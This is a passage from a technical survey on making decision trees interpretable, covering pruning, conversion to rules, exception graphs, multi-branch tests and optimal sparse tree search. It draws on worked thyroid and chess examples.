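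A tree that has been pruned too much does badly on both the training cases and new cases, and restoring the last branch removed improves its accuracy on new cases. A rare class may also have disappeared from the leaves. In the Swiss heart data, for example, only 6.5% of the cases belonged to the smaller class, and pruning tended to reduce the tree to a single leaf that never predicted it. Overall accuracy still improved, so it is important to check the errors for each class separately.

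A tree of the right size can still be badly pruned, because a method can cut too much in one place and too little in another. This seems to have happened when Esposito's group applied reduced-error pruning to the glass data. The pruned trees were close to the ideal size but significantly less accurate than the unpruned ones. The safest approach is to show the specialist a list of the branches that pruning removed, with the number of cases in each. The specialist may recognize a two-case branch as a well-known exception, which no formula could have distinguished from noise.

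## Turning a tree into rules or another shorter form

Every path in a tree begins with the root test, including paths to leaves where that test makes no difference. Pruning can delete a branch, but it can't remove a test from one path and leave it in the others. If each path becomes a separate production rule, each rule can drop the conditions it doesn't need. This also removes much of the length caused by repeated subtrees.

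### Quinlan's conversion

*Generating Production Rules from Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1987) describes a procedure that uses the training cases first to simplify individual rules and then to refine the whole set.

1. Write each path as a rule. The answers along the path become the conditions, and the class at the leaf becomes the conclusion. A tree with 14 leaves gives 14 rules.
2. Simplify each rule separately. Drop a condition if the rule is at least as certain without it, or if its apparent usefulness could easily be due to chance.
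3. Delete duplicates, since rules from different paths may now be identical.
4. Consider the rules together, and discard any whose removal costs no accuracy on the training cases.
5. Add a default class for cases that satisfy none of the rules.

The second step does most of the work on individual rules. It measures certainty with a certainty factor, which is the share of the covered cases that the rule gets right, after subtracting half a case:

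CF = (correct − ½) / covered

Subtracting half a case matters only when a rule covers very few cases. A rule that is right on both of its cases scores 0.75, while one that is right on all 200 of its cases scores 0.9975.

To judge one condition, the program takes the training cases that satisfy all the rule's other conditions and splits them into those that satisfy this one and those that don't. The figures below are invented for illustration. In each row, all 20 cases that satisfy the condition belong to the rule's class, so the certainty factor with the condition is 0.975.

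| Cases that don't satisfy the condition | CF without the condition | Probability of so clear a split by chance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, all of the rule's class | 0.983 | not needed | drop |
| 9, one of another class | 0.948 | 31% | drop |
| 5, all of other classes | 0.780 | 0.002% | keep |

In the first row, the rule becomes slightly more certain without the condition, so the program drops it. In the second, the rule becomes less certain, so the program applies Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would divide the cases this sharply. Here, one of the 29 cases is an exception, and it is among the nine that don't satisfy the condition. If the condition had nothing to do with the class, that would still happen 9 times in 29, or 31% of the time. The program keeps the condition only if this probability is below a chosen limit, so with a limit of 1%, for example,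 it would drop this one. As with pruning, the program can lose a rare but genuine exception this way.

A path can lose nearly all its conditions when it is turned into a rule. In the thyroid example below, one path reaches the class "negative" after five tests, while the matching rule has a single condition, a high level of the hormone thyroxine. The other tests on that path help to separate patients at other leaves but aren't needed for this conclusion, so a doctor checking the rule has only one blood result to consider.

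Quinlan found that the finished rules were usually both simpler than the tree and more accurate on unseen cases. The rules also make it possible to combine several trees. There is no obvious way to merge two trees with different root tests, but their rules can be pooled, and the fourth step can then select the useful ones. *c4.5rules*, the manual page for the rule program that accompanies C4.5, describes this as a standard feature. The program selects rules from each tree, merges the selections and then selects again.

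### Overlaps, gaps and defaults

In a tree, every case reaches exactly one leaf. Dropping conditions from the rules removes this guarantee. A case may satisfy two rules with different conclusions, or none, so a reader needs to know how to settle conflicts and what the default conclusion is.

The tutorial *C5.0*, written for the commercial successor to C4.5, shows how much this matters using 2,772 thyroid cases from the Garvan Institute in Sydney. The main measurements are TSH (the hormone that stimulates the thyroid), TT4 (total thyroxine, the main hormone the thyroid makes) and FTI (an index calculated from TT4). A high TSH suggests an underactive gland. "Primary" means the gland itself is failing, and "compensated" means the extra TSH is still keeping its output normal. "Negative" means the patient doesn't have an underactive thyroid.

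The tree has 14 leaves, and the program converts it to seven rules:

| Rule | Conditions | Class | Cases covered | Wrong | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSH above 6, TT4 at most 37, no thyroid surgery | primary | 31 | 0 | 0.970 |
| 2 | TSH above 6, FTI at most 65 | primary | 63 | 6 | 0.892 |
| 3 | TSH above 6 | compensated | 270 | 116 | 0.570 |
| 4 | TSH at most 6 | negative | 2,225 | 2 | 0.999 |
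| 5 | FTI above 65, takes thyroxine | negative | 296 | 0 | 0.997 |
| 6 | TT4 above 153 | negative | 240 | 0 | 0.996 |
| 7 | FTI above 65, has had thyroid surgery | negative | 29 | 0 | 0.968 |

The default class is "negative". On 1,000 new cases the tree is wrong about 0.4% and the rules about 0.5%.

According to the tutorial, rules are generally easier to understand than trees because each one describes a specific context for a class. Rule 3 doesn't fit that description well. It has one condition, whereas the tree's only path to "compensated" has six, but it is wrong about 43% of the patients it covers. It is a good rule only if read as "compensated, unless another rule applies", so it would be dangerous for a doctor to use it by itself. In experiments with readers, rules have had no clear advantage over trees either.

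When rules conflict, C5.0 settles the conflict by a vote. Each rule that applies adds its confidence to the total for its class, and C5.0 predicts the class with the highest total. Suppose a patient on thyroxine has never had thyroid surgery and has a TSH of 10, a TT4 of 80 and an FTI of 80. Rule 3 gives "compensated" 0.570 and rule 5 gives "negative" 0.997, so the prediction is "negative". A computer can do this easily, but few people would want to do the addition by hand while seeing a patient.

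### How C4.5 ordered the rules

C4.5 arranged its rules in a way that suits a human reader better, which *A guide to the verbose output of the C4.5 production rule generator* describes in detail. The program works on one class at a time and starts with an empty set of rules. At each step it drops a rule if doing so adds no errors. Otherwise it adds the rule with the fewest counterexamples among those that would reduce the number of errors. It stops when it can do neither. The default class is the one with the most training cases that no rule covers.

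The program then orders the classes by how many cases their rules wrongly assign to them (false positives), fewest first. To classify a case, the reader takes the first class with a rule that applies to it. This order limits errors because once a rule assigns a case to the wrong class, the rules further down can't correct it.

Applied to the seven thyroid rules, this puts "negative" first with two false positives, then "primary" with six and "compensated" with 116. The rules can then be set out like this:

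```
1. Negative if
      TSH is at most 6
      or TT4 is above 153
      or FTI is above 65 and the patient takes thyroxine
      or FTI is above 65 and the patient has had thyroid surgery
2. Otherwise primary if TSH is above 6 and
      FTI is at most 65
      or TT4 is at most 37 and there was no thyroid surgery
3. Otherwise compensated if TSH is above 6
4. Otherwise negative
```

This list gives the same answer as C5.0's vote for every combination of results, and the reader needs no arithmetic. The fourth line matters only when TSH is missing, because any TSH value satisfies either rule 3 or rule 4. Someone reading the original table would probably not notice that.

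Writing out the rules also makes it easier to see where they differ from the tree. For a patient who has had thyroid surgery and has a TSH above 6 and an FTI of 30, the tree gives "negative" and the rule list gives "primary". The tree's leaf for such patients is based on about two training cases, so the tree may well be wrong, but a specialist should decide. Neither version can diagnose secondary hypothyroidism, in which the fault lies outside the thyroid. Only two training patients had it, and the tree classified both as negative.

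C4.5 also changed how the 1987 procedure drops conditions from a rule. It compares pessimistic estimates of the rule's error rate, and uses Fisher's test only if the user asks for it. *MDL and Categorical Theories (Continued)* (Quinlan, 1995) revises how the program uses description length to choose rules, and reports a small but useful gain in accuracy on 25 data sets.

The full conversion can be slow. Frank and Witten, in *Generating Accurate Rule Sets Without Global Optimization*, count five stages and point out that on noisy data the running time can grow with the cube of the number of cases, so doubling the data can make the conversion take eight times as long. Their program, PART, grows part of a pruned tree, turns the leaf that covers the most cases into a rule, and throws the rest of the tree away. It then removes the cases that the rule covers and repeats the process on the rest.

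Growing a tree to get one rule avoids pruning that rule too early, although it seems wasteful. Simpler programs build a rule one condition at a time and prune it immediately, before building the others. In one of Frank and Witten's examples, the first rule is wrong about 5 of 35 pruning cases. A rule with no conditions, which calls everything positive, is wrong about 14 of 110, a slightly lower rate. The program therefore keeps the empty rule and never finds the other two rules, which together with the first would have made 11 errors.

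On 34 data sets, PART was significantly more accurate than C4.5's rules on nine and significantly less accurate on six, a split close to what chance would give. The rule sets were of similar size. But PART produces one long ordered list, in which each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed to match. With C4.5's arrangement, the reader has to remember only which classes have failed to match, and there are usually far fewer classes than rules. C4.5 is probably the better choice when a specialist will read the result, despite its extra computing time.

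### Linear trees

The ordered thyroid list is a chain, like the linear trees that Shapiro thought people could handle, except that each step in a linear tree tests a single attribute.

In *Generating Rules from Examples*, Arbab and Michie (1985) regarded linear trees as more understandable and wanted programs to produce them deliberately. They cited several experiments as showing a need for trees that are more linear but still efficient. Their algorithm is designed to build linear trees, and it improves on the execution efficiency of AOCDL, an earlier program with the same aim.

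A linear tree can be slow to reach an answer. A balanced tree of yes-no tests with eight leaves takes three tests for every case. A linear tree with eight leaves has seven tests, and if the leaves are equally common, the average case needs about 4.4 of them. The linear tree does better when its first tests classify most of the cases. In the Garvan data, testing whether TSH is at most 6 is enough to classify 89% of patients.

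Chains also have a drawback for readers, because a linear tree is as deep as a tree with that many leaves can be. In Piltaver's experiment, the depth of the leaf slowed people down more than the number of leaves did. But someone following a chain never has to remember which branch they took at an earlier fork. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

Some concepts have no linear tree. For "(A and B) or (C and D)", no single answer settles the class. If A is true, B might still be false, and if A is false, C and D might both be true. Both branches from the root therefore need further tests. If someone defines "A and B" as an attribute, a linear tree can test that attribute, then C, then D. If "C and D" is an attribute too, two tests are enough. Shapiro's experts defined attributes like these when they named subproblems. A linearizing program can put good attributes in a convenient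 order, but the chain will be short only if the attributes already match the concept.

### Rules with exceptions

The exception graphs that Gaines used for Shapiro's rook ending can fork and still avoid repetition. To use one, you start from the usual conclusion, follow every branch whose conditions hold and let each new conclusion replace the previous one. Exceptions can have exceptions of their own. Branches can also rejoin, so that two alternatives share whatever comes after them. Here is the graph that Gaines's program, Induct, produced for Cendrowska's 24 contact-lens cases:

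```
No lenses
   unless tear production is normal, and then
      if not astigmatic: soft lenses
         unless short-sighted and presbyopic: no lenses
      if astigmatic, and either young or short-sighted: hard lenses
```

Presbyopic patients have lost near focus with age. The reader can work out when any one conclusion holds by looking only at the conditions above it and the exceptions immediately below it in the graph.

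Gaines wanted to compare trees, rules and graphs on a single scale, and so treated all three as graphs and scored them with this formula:

complexity = (nodes + 2 × excess arcs + 2 × clauses) / 5

A clause is a single condition or conclusion. Excess arcs are the outgoing arrows beyond the first at each node, which Gaines counts because they make a diagram tangled. Dividing by five makes the score of a tree with only yes-no tests equal to its number of nodes. All the versions below classify the 24 contact-lens cases correctly:

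| Form | Nodes | Excess arcs | Clauses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID3 tree | 14 | 7 | 23 | 14.8 |
| Rules from PRISM | 9 | 0 | 34 | 15.4 |
| The same rules with shared conditions merged | 13 | 3 | 19 | 11.4 |
| Merged rules with "no lenses" as the default | 10 | 3 | 11 | 7.6 |
| Induct's graph | 8 | 2 | 11 | 6.8 |

For the tree, the sum is (14 + 14 + 46) / 5 = 14.8. Writing the same knowledge as separate rules makes the score slightly worse. Merging shared conditions then saves 4.0 points, adding a default saves another 3.8, and allowing exceptions to have exceptions saves only 0.8. Most of the benefit therefore comes from adding a default to an ordinary set of rules and grouping the rules that begin with the same conditions.

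The second example has 647 positions from the ending of rook against knight, described by seven attributes. This is a much easier problem than the one behind Quinlan's opaque tree, which needed 49 attributes. ID3 produced a tree with 30 nodes by Gaines's count and a score of 33.2. C4.5 produced 15 rules with a score of 31.0. Induct's graph scored 6.2, and it is short enough to give in full:

```
Safe
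   unless the rook, the black king and the knight are in line,
   the rook bears on both of them, and either
      the black king is at distance 3 from the knight
      or the knight is at distance 1 from the white king: lost
         unless the black king is at distance 1 from the rook: safe
            unless the white king is also at distance 1 from it: lost
```

A chess player can see the reasons for this. The rook attacks the black king and the knight together, which normally wins the knight. If the black king is next to the rook, it can escape by capturing the rook, unless the white king protects the rook. The tree spreads this idea over several branches and repeats the distance between the black king and the rook three times. Gaines thought an expert would more plausibly use the graphs than the tree or the rules, and for this example that seems right.

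The scores are weaker evidence, because Gaines chose the weights so that certain changes to a graph, such as merging shared conditions, would always lower the score. A low score for a merged graph therefore can't show that merging helps people. Gaines found that the scores corresponded reasonably well to how complex the graphs looked. He suggested experiments to compare the scores with readers' understanding, but never tested the formula on readers.

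Readers may find the graphs harder than the scores suggest. Each exception is a hidden negation, since "soft lenses" in the first graph means "soft lenses if the patient is not both short-sighted and presbyopic". In Piltaver's experiment, negation slowed readers more than extra leaves did. The chess graph has exceptions three levels deep, and a reader who stops one level too early gets the opposite answer.

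The best graph can also depend on how common each kind of case is. Gaines repeated most of the contact-lens cases to make a set of 46 in which one group of exceptions was a smaller proportion of the total. The logic of the problem was unchanged, but Induct produced a different graph, with a score of 7.0. It gave hard lenses to all astigmatic patients with normal tears, then made an exception for long-sighted patients and a further exception for young ones. Gaines imagines experts debating which version is better. The difference in score, 0.2, is too small to outweigh an expert's preference for one version.

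### Tests with more than two branches

Another way to shorten the paths is to let each test do more. The Garvan tree has a branch where it first tests whether TT4 is above 153 and then whether it is at most 37. One test with three answers could replace both:

```
TT4?
    at most 37     -> primary
    37 to 153      -> compensated
    above 153      -> negative
```

The number of leaves stays the same, and patients with a TT4 of 153 or less need one fewer test. ID3 already made such splits for attributes with named values, like wet, dry and blustery weather. For numerical attributes, the program also has to set the number of intervals and their boundaries.

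*Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents MBNDT, a program that starts with a full tree in which every test has up to three or four branches. It then adjusts all the tests, boundaries and leaves together by gradient descent, the method of gradual correction that also trains neural networks. After training, it removes every branch that no training case used. In one comparison, this step alone reduced the average number of leaves from 60.7 to 22.9 with no significant change in accuracy.

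The researchers compared MBNDT with CART and two other tree programs on 21 two-class data sets, limiting every tree to a depth of four. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so that a tree can't score well by always predicting the more common class. MBNDT averaged 0.832 and CART, the best of the others, averaged 0.822. A case went through an average of 2.95 tests with MBNDT and 3.42 with CART. But MBNDT's trees averaged 20.6 leaves, twice CART's 10.3.

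A second experiment varied only the number of branches that MBNDT could use, and kept its other settings fixed:

| Branches allowed per test | Balanced accuracy | Tests per case | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.820 | 3.22 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 0.833 | 3.12 | 16.0 |
| 4 | 0.832 | 3.09 | 23.3 |

Moving from two branches to three improved accuracy but hardly shortened the paths, and a fourth branch mainly added leaves. Even the small reduction in the number of tests may overstate the benefit to a reader, since a test with three answers takes more reading than one with two. Piltaver's readers were divided about which kind of test they preferred. Park and colleagues did not run a study with people, and they say that neither path length nor the number of leaves establishes that a person can interpret a tree.

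Their trees best suit someone who will classify one case at a time and never needs to review the whole tree. Even then, the averages hide large differences between data sets. On the colic data, MBNDT's trees had 4 leaves to CART's 9.2 and were slightly more accurate. On data from a gamma-ray telescope, MBNDT's trees were also more accurate (0.798 against 0.754), but they averaged 77 leaves, compared with about 15 for CART's.

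## Finding the smallest tree for an acceptable error

A tree with 77 leaves may be worth running on a computer, but few people would want to read it. If all its branches are useful, making it much smaller means accepting some extra errors. A program can either prune a tree it has already grown, choosing the cuts that add the fewest errors, or search all the trees it could have grown instead.

### An almost correct definition with five leaves

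Bohanec and Bratko (1994), in *Trading Accuracy for Simplicity in Decision Trees*, start from a tree that is completely correct but too large to explain, whereas pruning against noise assumes that some branches are mistakes. They quote Donald Knuth's remark that to teach students a concept, you first have to tell them a lie and then work through the exceptions. They also had a practical reason for simplifying trees, because users of DECMAK, a program that supports decisions in fields such as personnel management and investment planning, had asked to see its knowledge at several levels of detail.

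Their example is a chess position with a white king, a white rook and a black king, and with White to move. The position is illegal if the black king is already under attack, since Black should have dealt with that on the previous move, or if two pieces share a square. There are 64 × 64 × 64 = 262,144 ways to place the pieces. A correct tree has ten tests and 11 leaves. The best pruned version with five leaves looks like this, with the number of positions at each leaf:

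```
Are the kings on the same square or next to each other?
  yes -> illegal (30,976)
  no  -> Is the rook on the black king's file?
    yes -> illegal (28,896)
    no  -> Is the rook on the black king's rank?
      yes -> illegal (25,284)
      no  -> Are the rook and the white king on the same square?
        yes -> illegal (2,940)
        no  -> legal (174,048)
```

Accuracy rises with the size of the pruned tree as follows:

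| Leaves | Positions wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86,976 | 66.82% |
| 2 | 56,000 | 78.64% |
| 3 | 28,224 | 89.23% |
| 4 | 4,060 | 98.45% |
| 5 | 1,120 | 99.57% |
| 11 | 0 | 100% |

The second, third and fourth leaves each add at least nine percentage points. The fifth adds about one, and the last six together add less than half a point. Stopping at four or five leaves is therefore sensible.

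All 1,120 mistakes of the five-leaf tree are positions in which the white king stands between the rook and the black king and blocks the attack. The full tree needs six more tests to cover them, three for files and three for ranks. A chess player could instead add "unless the white king is in the way". It is therefore useful to look at the errors before choosing a point on the curve, because 1,120 unrelated mistakes would be much harder to explain.

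### The best pruned tree of every size

A balanced tree of yes-no tests with 64 leaves has about 210 billion pruned versions, so a program can't compare them one by one. Bohanec and Bratko use dynamic programming, which solves small parts of a problem, stores the answers and combines them to solve larger parts. This works because pruning one branch doesn't affect the errors in another.

The program starts at the bottom of the tree. For each branch, it lists the fewest extra errors that would result from removing one leaf, two leaves and so on. In one of the paper's examples, a tree with 15 leaves correctly classifies 18 cases. Two of its branches, B and C, have these lists:

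| Leaves removed | Extra errors in B | Extra errors in C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not possible | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | not possible |

To remove six leaves from B and C together, the program can take two from B and four from C, which adds 1 + 2 = 3 errors. Taking four from B and two from C, or five from B and one from C, would add 4 errors. The program records the three-error option and continues up the tree. At the root it has a list for the whole tree, from which the user can pick the smallest tree with an acceptable error.

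A branch that is missing from one tree on this list can return in a smaller one. In the example, the best tree with 13 leaves lacks branch F, while the best tree with 12 leaves keeps F and lacks another branch. Cost-complexity pruning never restores a branch, and it skips many sizes. Here its original version produces pruned trees with 12, 4, 3 and 1 leaves. A reader who can manage ten leaves would have to take the four-leaf tree, which makes five errors, although a ten-leaf tree exists that makes only two.

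Computing the complete list for trees with 80 leaves took only 0.13 seconds on a PC of the early 1990s. A simpler method, which always makes the least harmful next cut, was usually almost as good. On one kind of artificial problem, it matched the best accuracy at every size in 67 of 100 trials. In the other 33, it fell well behind at some sizes, by as much as 11 percentage points.

Bohanec and Bratko also compared 534 tables that experts had filled in for DECMAK with artificial data. They assigned the classes in the artificial data at random. For problems with three attributes of three values each and four classes, a tree needed about 20 leaves to reach 90% accuracy on the artificial data. On the 39 real tables of the same dimensions, a tree needed about 10.

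Real knowledge is easier to summarize than random classes, which have no pattern. But these tables contained experts' judgments, and most had only two to five attributes. Measured data might allow less simplification, because experts filling in a table may be more consistent than patients or machines. Bohanec and Bratko expected smaller trees to be easier to understand, but they left that question, and how much accuracy people need, to later research.

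### Growing a large tree and cutting it down

The chess tree contained no noise. In *Overpruning Large Decision Trees* (1991), Catlett studied the same trade-off on ten noisy problems, including five thyroid disorders, sleep recordings and positions from the game Othello. Overpruning means cutting a tree further than accuracy requires. The user sets a maximum number of nodes, and the program starts with a tree that C4.5 has already pruned. It then repeatedly makes the cut with the smallest estimated increase in errors per node removed. An earlier version ignored how many nodes each cut removed, and tended to make small cuts at the edges of the tree when removing one large branch would have done less harm.

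Someone who wants a small tree could also grow one from a small sample. In each of ten domains, Catlett grew one tree from a tenth of the training cases and another from all of them, then pruned the second to the size of the first. The overpruned trees made fewer errors on new cases in all ten domains. They still did better in nine of the ten when the program could use all the training cases to prune the small-sample trees. More cases allow a program to choose better tests, and pruning keeps the tests near the root.

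In all ten of Catlett's domains, even half the training set gave less accurate trees than the full set. For Othello, the error rate was 20.8% with half the cases and 16.8% with all of them. Oates and Jensen advise discarding surplus cases, but they stopped discarding when accuracy began to suffer, whereas Catlett's samples were small enough to lose useful information. If there is enough computing time, it is safer to grow the tree from all the cases and then prune it.

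The uncut trees were more accurate than the overpruned ones in nine of the ten domains. Catlett suggested showing an expert a series of trees in order of increasing complexity, so the expert could see what each addition contributes.

### A score for every possible tree

Cutting can't correct a bad choice at the root. To do that, a program has to compare trees that begin with different tests, and it needs a score that takes both errors and size into account. The usual one is

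score = error rate + λ × number of leaves

where λ is the penalty for a leaf and a lower score is better. Suppose λ is 0.01. A tree with eight leaves and 5% error scores 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13. One with four leaves and 7% error scores 0.07 + 0.04 = 0.11, so the smaller tree wins.

The penalty λ sets how much accuracy to trade for readability. At 0.01, an extra leaf is worthwhile only if it corrects more than 1% of the training cases. If λ were below 0.005, the eight-leaf tree would be selected instead. The data don't determine the right value, so it is sensible to try several penalties and look at the resulting trees.

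Cost-complexity pruning makes the same trade-off, but compares only pruned versions of one tree. An optimal tree has the best score on the training data among all trees of a permitted kind. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees of depth four for only 20 yes-no attributes. Finding an optimal tree is also NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently.

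### Ruling out trees without examining them

The fastest exact methods use branch and bound, which Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) describe in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*. The program calculates a lower limit on the score of any tree that starts with certain splits. If it has already found a tree with a better (lower) score than this limit, it can discard all the trees that start with those splits at once.

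For example, with 1,000 training cases and a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, a tree can be scored at one point for each error and ten for each leaf. The program has already found a tree with four leaves and 70 errors, which scores 110. It now tries a different root test, which splits the cases into two groups, and finds that no subtree for the left group can score below 95.

The program has not yet searched the right group, where a single leaf would make 60 errors and score 70. A subtree with at least one test has at least two leaves, so it scores at least 20. Any tree with this root test therefore scores at least 95 + 20 = 115, and the program can discard all such trees without searching the right group.

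By the same reasoning, the program can stop at a single leaf if that leaf would make ten errors or fewer, because it scores at most 20 and no subtree with a test can beat it. Every tree also misclassifies at least one of two clashing cases, so the program can add that error to its lower limit in advance.

Dynamic programming saves further work. The cases where A and B are both true form the same group whether the tree tests A or B first. The program finds the best subtree for that group once, stores it and looks it up the next time.

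*Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (Tu and Fan, 2026) outlines how these methods developed. OSDT (2019) and GOSDT (2020) combine a size penalty with strong rules for discarding trees. MurTree (2022) limits the number of nodes instead and has a fast routine for subtrees of depth two. This routine counts how many cases of each class have each attribute and each pair of attributes, and gets the other counts by subtraction. For example, if 40 positive cases have A and 15 of those also have B, then 25 have A without B. The routine can score every subtree of depth two from these counts without dividing the cases again.

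### The cost of yes-no attributes and depth limits

Most of these programs accept only yes-no attributes. An attribute with three values, such as the weather in the umbrella example, becomes three yes-no attributes ("Is it wet?" and so on). A numerical attribute becomes one yes-no attribute for each possible cutoff. In Tu and Fan's version of a credit-scoring data set, 23 attributes became 758 yes-no ones.

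A shorter list of cutoffs makes the search faster, but the result is then optimal only for that list. If the list for TSH in the thyroid data contains 5 and 10 but not 6, the program can't choose 6, even if it works better. A specialist can supply the cutoffs that people in the field already use. The tree may then make a few more errors, but its questions will be familiar to them.

Upadhya and Cohen (2026), in *Literati*, choose candidate cutoffs separately for each group of cases instead of using a fixed list. They also allow a test to have several cutoffs, so temperatures below 36 and above 38 degrees could lead to the same branch. Each test and each cutoff within it adds a penalty to the score. Across 24 data sets, their trees were more accurate on both training and new cases than those of other leading methods. The penalty for cutoffs helps readers because it discourages long tests like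 the ones C4.5 produced by grouping values.

Exact searches also need a limit on depth, often four or five. A tree of yes-no tests with a depth of four has at most 16 leaves. The five-leaf chess tree above just fits within that depth, but the complete 11-leaf version doesn't because one of its paths has six tests.

A depth limit can exclude trees that are easy to read, such as a linear tree with the seven tests that Shapiro allowed. Babbar and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues in which people found deep trees more interpretable than shallow ones with the same number of leaves. These were readers' opinions, but they suggest that limiting depth does more to reduce computation than to make trees readable.

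### Faster searches

ID3's predecessor looked several steps ahead before choosing a test, but Quinlan dropped this lookahead to save computation. Babbar and colleagues revive and improve it. Their program, SPLIT, searches thoroughly near the root and chooses tests greedily further down. Greedy choices do the most harm near the root because they affect every case below them, while those near the leaves are usually close to the best available. After choosing the upper tests, SPLIT replaces the greedy lower branches with optimal ones.

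SPLIT runs more than 100 times faster than the leading exact methods, with a negligible loss in performance. Some older lookahead programs could produce worse trees than a purely greedy method because they still optimized a local measure such as information gain, whereas SPLIT optimizes the score of the whole tree. Babbar and colleagues prove that a greedy method based on entropy can't achieve a better training score than SPLIT under the same limits.

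Tu and Fan shrink the data instead. Their program, Adaptive STreeD, starts with the 20 yes-no attributes that a random forest (a large collection of trees) ranks as most important. It looks for the best tree that uses only those attributes, keeps the ones in that tree, replaces the others with new candidates and searches again. With only 20 attributes, many cases become identical, so the program merges each group of identical cases into one case with a larger weight. Merging doesn't change which tree is best for those attributes, and by itself it made the search up to 121 times faster.

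They tested the program on five data sets with between 10,459 and 786,363 cases, and gave every method ten minutes. The median running times were:

| Maximum depth | Adaptive STreeD | Search with all attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.4 s | 7.2 s |
| 3 | 12.7 s | 98.5 s |
| 4 | 17.8 s | 607.1 s |
| 5 | 42.1 s | no tree |
| 6 | 94.9 s | no tree |
| 7 | 223.9 s | no tree |

At depths of two to four, accuracy on new cases was practically the same with the shortcut as with the full search, on average 0.08 percentage points higher. But the program can prove only that a tree is the best for a particular set of 20 attributes, so a tree that uses attributes it never tried could be better.

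In *Learning Sparse Decision Trees via Transformer Variational Auto-Encoders*, Fidone, Cascione and Guidotti (2026) train a neural network to represent trees as points in a continuous space, where nearby points represent similar trees. They then move toward points with better predicted scores. Their trees matched the predictive performance of near-optimal methods and were smaller.

### Whether smaller trees predict better

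The search is worthwhile only if it finds a better tree than the usual greedy method does. Babbar and colleagues, citing earlier comparisons, report that optimal trees are on average one to two percentage points more accurate than greedy trees, and as much as ten points more accurate on some data sets. Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, also found that optimal trees are on average smaller and more accurate. They rejected two common objections, that the advantage disappears with more data and that optimal trees are more prone to overfitting (learning chance patterns in the training data). But they found it essential to tune settings such as the size of the tree.

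Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, reached a less favorable result on 79 data sets with two classes. Ordinary greedy trees predicted slightly better than GOSDT's trees, which had far fewer nodes but took about 100 times longer to train.

The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. Billa's group used the F1 score, which depends on the share of positive cases a model finds and the share of its positive predictions that are right. Optimal methods usually minimize the total number of errors instead. Van der Linden's group considers it a major advantage of optimal methods that they can directly optimize whatever measure the user cares about, but that advantage is lost when researchers judge the trees by a measure the program didn't optimize.

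Billa's results support using the greedy tree when only the predictions matter, but GOSDT when a specialist will read the tree, because GOSDT's tree is much smaller and predicts almost as well. The few extra minutes of computing matter less than the expert's time.

A small tree can also fit the training data for the wrong reason. Suppose only one walk in the data called for an umbrella, and it was also the only walk on a Tuesday. A tree with the single test "Is it Tuesday?" and two leaves would classify every example correctly, although the correct tree needs three tests. In 1994 Murphy and Pazzani constructed every tree that made no errors on a set of training cases. On many of their problems, the smallest trees were on average less accurate on new cases than slightly larger ones.

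This is a sound objection to assuming that the smallest tree must be the truest. It applies less directly to the penalized score, which doesn't require a perfect fit and would exclude a leaf that corrected only one case in a thousand. But a meaningful test and a lucky one still score the same if they correct the same number of cases.

Xu, Ghosh and Tan (2026), in *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees*, show mathematically how the number of leaves affects accuracy on new cases. Their results cover both classes and numerical predictions. For numerical predictions, let E(L) be the unavoidable extra error of the best possible tree with L leaves, compared with a perfect model. If a program finds the tree with L leaves that best fits n training cases with d attributes, its extra error is, with high probability, at most about

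a × E(L) + b × L × log(nd) / n

where a and b don't depend on the number of leaves. The first part falls as the tree grows, because a larger tree can describe more detail. The second rises because there are more possible trees, and so more chances that one will fit the training cases by accident. With 10,000 cases and 20 attributes, L × log(nd) / n is about 0.01 for eight leaves and 0.02 for 16. With 100,000 cases, the figure for eight leaves falls to about an eighth of its previous value.

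The best size for prediction therefore depends on the problem and the amount of data. In Tu and Fan's experiments, trees of depth seven fitted the training data better than shallower ones, but accuracy on new cases improved as trees got shallower, down to a depth of three on two data sets, four on another two and five on the last. Below those depths, accuracy fell. Someone who needs an even smaller tree can expect to lose accuracy, as Catlett did in nine domains out of ten.

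### When the best tree asks an odd question

The penalized score counts only errors and leaves, so a test that puzzles every specialist adds no more to it than one they use daily. In the thyroid data, for example, FTI is derived from TT4, so replacing one with the other may barely change a tree's score. An endocrinologist might strongly prefer one of them, but an optimal search will pick whichever corrects one more training case.

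Specialists can remove attributes they dislike in advance, but often they don't know which ones those are until they see the tree. A program can then give them a choice by listing every tree whose score is close to the best. Researchers call this list a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event.

If the best score is 0.11 and the tolerance is 5%, the list includes every tree that scores up to 0.1155. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, a tree with three leaves qualifies if its error is at most 8.55%, one with four if it is at most 7.55%, and one with five if it is at most 6.55%. These trees may use quite different attributes.

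Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, note that the list may contain more than a trillion trees with only ten attributes and a depth of four. An earlier program, TreeFARMS, had to find the whole list before sorting it, and the user had to guess a suitable tolerance beforehand. Arslan and colleagues' program, SORTD, produces the trees in order, starting with the best, until the user has enough.

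SORTD keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side of a test. Suppose the two best subtrees on the left score 0.10 and 0.40, and the two best on the right score 0.10 and 0.32. The best combination scores 0.20. The next best replaces either the left subtree, for a total of 0.50, or the right one, for 0.42. SORTD returns the tree that scores 0.42 and saves the other for later. It doesn't calculate more combinations until it needs them.

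Arslan's group tested SORTD on 30 data sets with depth limits of three to five and lists of up to a million trees. SORTD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS and produced most lists in under ten seconds, even at a depth of five. It requires yes-no attributes, and deeper trees or larger data sets can make the task infeasible.

Heile and colleagues reduce the work further by accepting an incomplete list. Their program, PRAXIS, quickly estimates how good a tree each possible test could lead to and drops the tests whose estimates fall outside the tolerance. It can miss a good tree when an estimate is too pessimistic, but it recovered nearly all of the full list in most cases and ran orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods.

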